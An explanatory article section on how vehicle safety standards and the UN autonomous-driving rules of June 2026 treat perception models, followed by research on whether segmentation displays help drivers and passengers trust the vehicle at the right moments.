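ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions. It gives guidance on acceptable failure rates for hardware but, as an interviewee in Heyn and colleagues' study of monitors pointed out, relies on a careful development process for software. Another interviewee complained that the standard doesn't cover whether training data are representative. A segmentation model that labels a wet wall as road has not malfunctioned in the standard's sense, because the software correctly applied the model's weights.

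ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but can't cope with the situation. As Borg and colleagues summarise the process, the developer first identifies dangerous behaviour and the conditions that could trigger it, such as fog that hides a pedestrian. If the risk is too high, the developer changes the system or restricts where it may operate. The developer then tests the system in the known dangerous scenarios and runs further trials to find unknown ones. Any new scenarios are added to the known ones, and the process repeats until the remaining risk is acceptable.

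Under the standard, the company chooses the evidence and argues that it is sufficient. The standard doesn't set a minimum mIoU or a maximum calibration error.

Two other standards deal more directly with learning systems and driverless vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends the approach of the two older ISO standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles and to the data used to develop it. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists the topics the safety case must address but doesn't set a pass mark for perception.

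#### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They follow a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties of manufacturers:

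- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system;
- show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible;
- demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human;
- monitor and report its performance after the vehicles are on the road;
- equip each vehicle to record safety-relevant data.

These duties apply to the driving system as a whole. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir describes the rules as technology-neutral. A manufacturer can therefore use separate perception modules or an end-to-end network that produces no label map. An authority would see a segmentation score only if the manufacturer included it as evidence.

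Manufacturers' duty to monitor vehicles in use may matter more for perception than the tests before approval, because monitoring can reveal scenarios that no test set contained. Its value will depend on whether manufacturers also have to report perception errors that don't lead to a crash.

The forum added the same rules to two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved vehicle in all of them without further checks, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules through the 1998 agreement, which does not include mutual recognition.

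The vote on the UN rules doesn't approve any vehicle in the United States. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that countries in the 1998 agreement put such rules into effect through their own regulatory procedures. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in only afterwards. The EU, which has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, supported the UN rules.

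The reports differ on when the rules take effect. A UN official told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027, while WAM gave a period of about one month. The rules don't cover assistance systems, which include systems like Tesla's FSD as long as a driver has to supervise them.

### What do drivers and passengers learn from a display?

A vehicle can show people some of what it perceives. A screen or an augmented-reality windscreen might tint pedestrians and cars in different colours, draw the planned path, or warn that the system is uncertain. Researchers usually measure how these displays affect trust, mental effort and situation awareness (knowing what is happening on the road and what is likely to happen next).

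Colley, Eder and colleagues tested a segmentation display in augmented reality in 2021. It improved situation awareness but changed neither trust nor mental effort, according to the summary of earlier research in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026). The same summary reports other effects for other kinds of display:

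| Display | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Segmentation labels in augmented reality | Better situation awareness, no change in trust or mental effort |
| The vehicle's own planned path | More trust |
| Predicted paths of other road users | More mental effort |
| A simple human-like symbol for uncertainty | Better situation awareness and more trust |

More information is therefore not always better. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found a similar trade-off with explanations of the vehicle's behaviour. It distinguished explanations of what the vehicle perceives, what this means, and what will happen next. Drivers trusted the vehicle most when told what its perceptions meant, but these explanations also demanded more mental effort. A segmentation overlay mainly shows what the vehicle perceives. It marks a pedestrian but does not show whether the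 vehicle will stop for her.

First impressions may also fade. The 74 participants in the 2026 study used such displays on three days, which is closer to everyday use than a single session but much shorter than the time people own a car.

#### Raised trust and well-placed trust

None of these findings shows that people trusted the vehicle at the right moments. Trust is well placed if it is high when the vehicle perceives the scene correctly and low when it doesn't, which is similar to the calibration of a model's confidence.

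Suppose passengers rate their trust from 0 to 100 in many scenes, and the vehicle overlooks something important in a tenth of them:

| | Trust when perception is right | Trust when it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60 | 55 | 59.5 |
| Display A | 75 | 72 | 74.7 |
| Display B | 70 | 35 | 66.5 |

Display A would look better in a study that reports only average trust, even though it leads people to trust the vehicle almost as much when it is wrong as when it is right. Display B raises trust less but helps people notice the vehicle's errors.

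A segmentation overlay could work like B if the error is easy to see. A passenger who notices a pedestrian without a coloured tint has good reason to worry. But she has to be looking at that part of the road, and this check fails at night, when the camera image may show her as little as it shows the model. Neat colours can also make a wrong label look convincing, since an ordinary overlay gives a label with 40% confidence the same tint as one with 99%.

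Adding an uncertainty map would help only to the extent that it marks the pixels the model has mislabelled. A display based on the entropy maps that researchers tested on dark streets would often flag correct labels and miss wrong ones, misleading people who believed it. The finding that an uncertainty symbol raised trust therefore doesn't show whether that trust was justified. People may have relied on the vehicle more because they expected a warning before any failure, which is reasonable only if the warning usually comes.

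To test whether a display improves people's judgement, researchers could show drivers recorded drives in which a real model made known errors, and ask them to intervene whenever they think it necessary. The researchers would then compare, with and without the display, how many errors drivers catch in time and how often they intervene unnecessarily. This measures reliance directly, whereas a questionnaire records what people say about it.

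The result matters most for drivers who have to supervise the system, because they can still brake. Passengers in a robotaxi usually can't correct a perception error, and their trust mainly affects whether they get in. They therefore depend on the manufacturer's evidence and the regulator's checks, even though a screen shows them pedestrians in colour.
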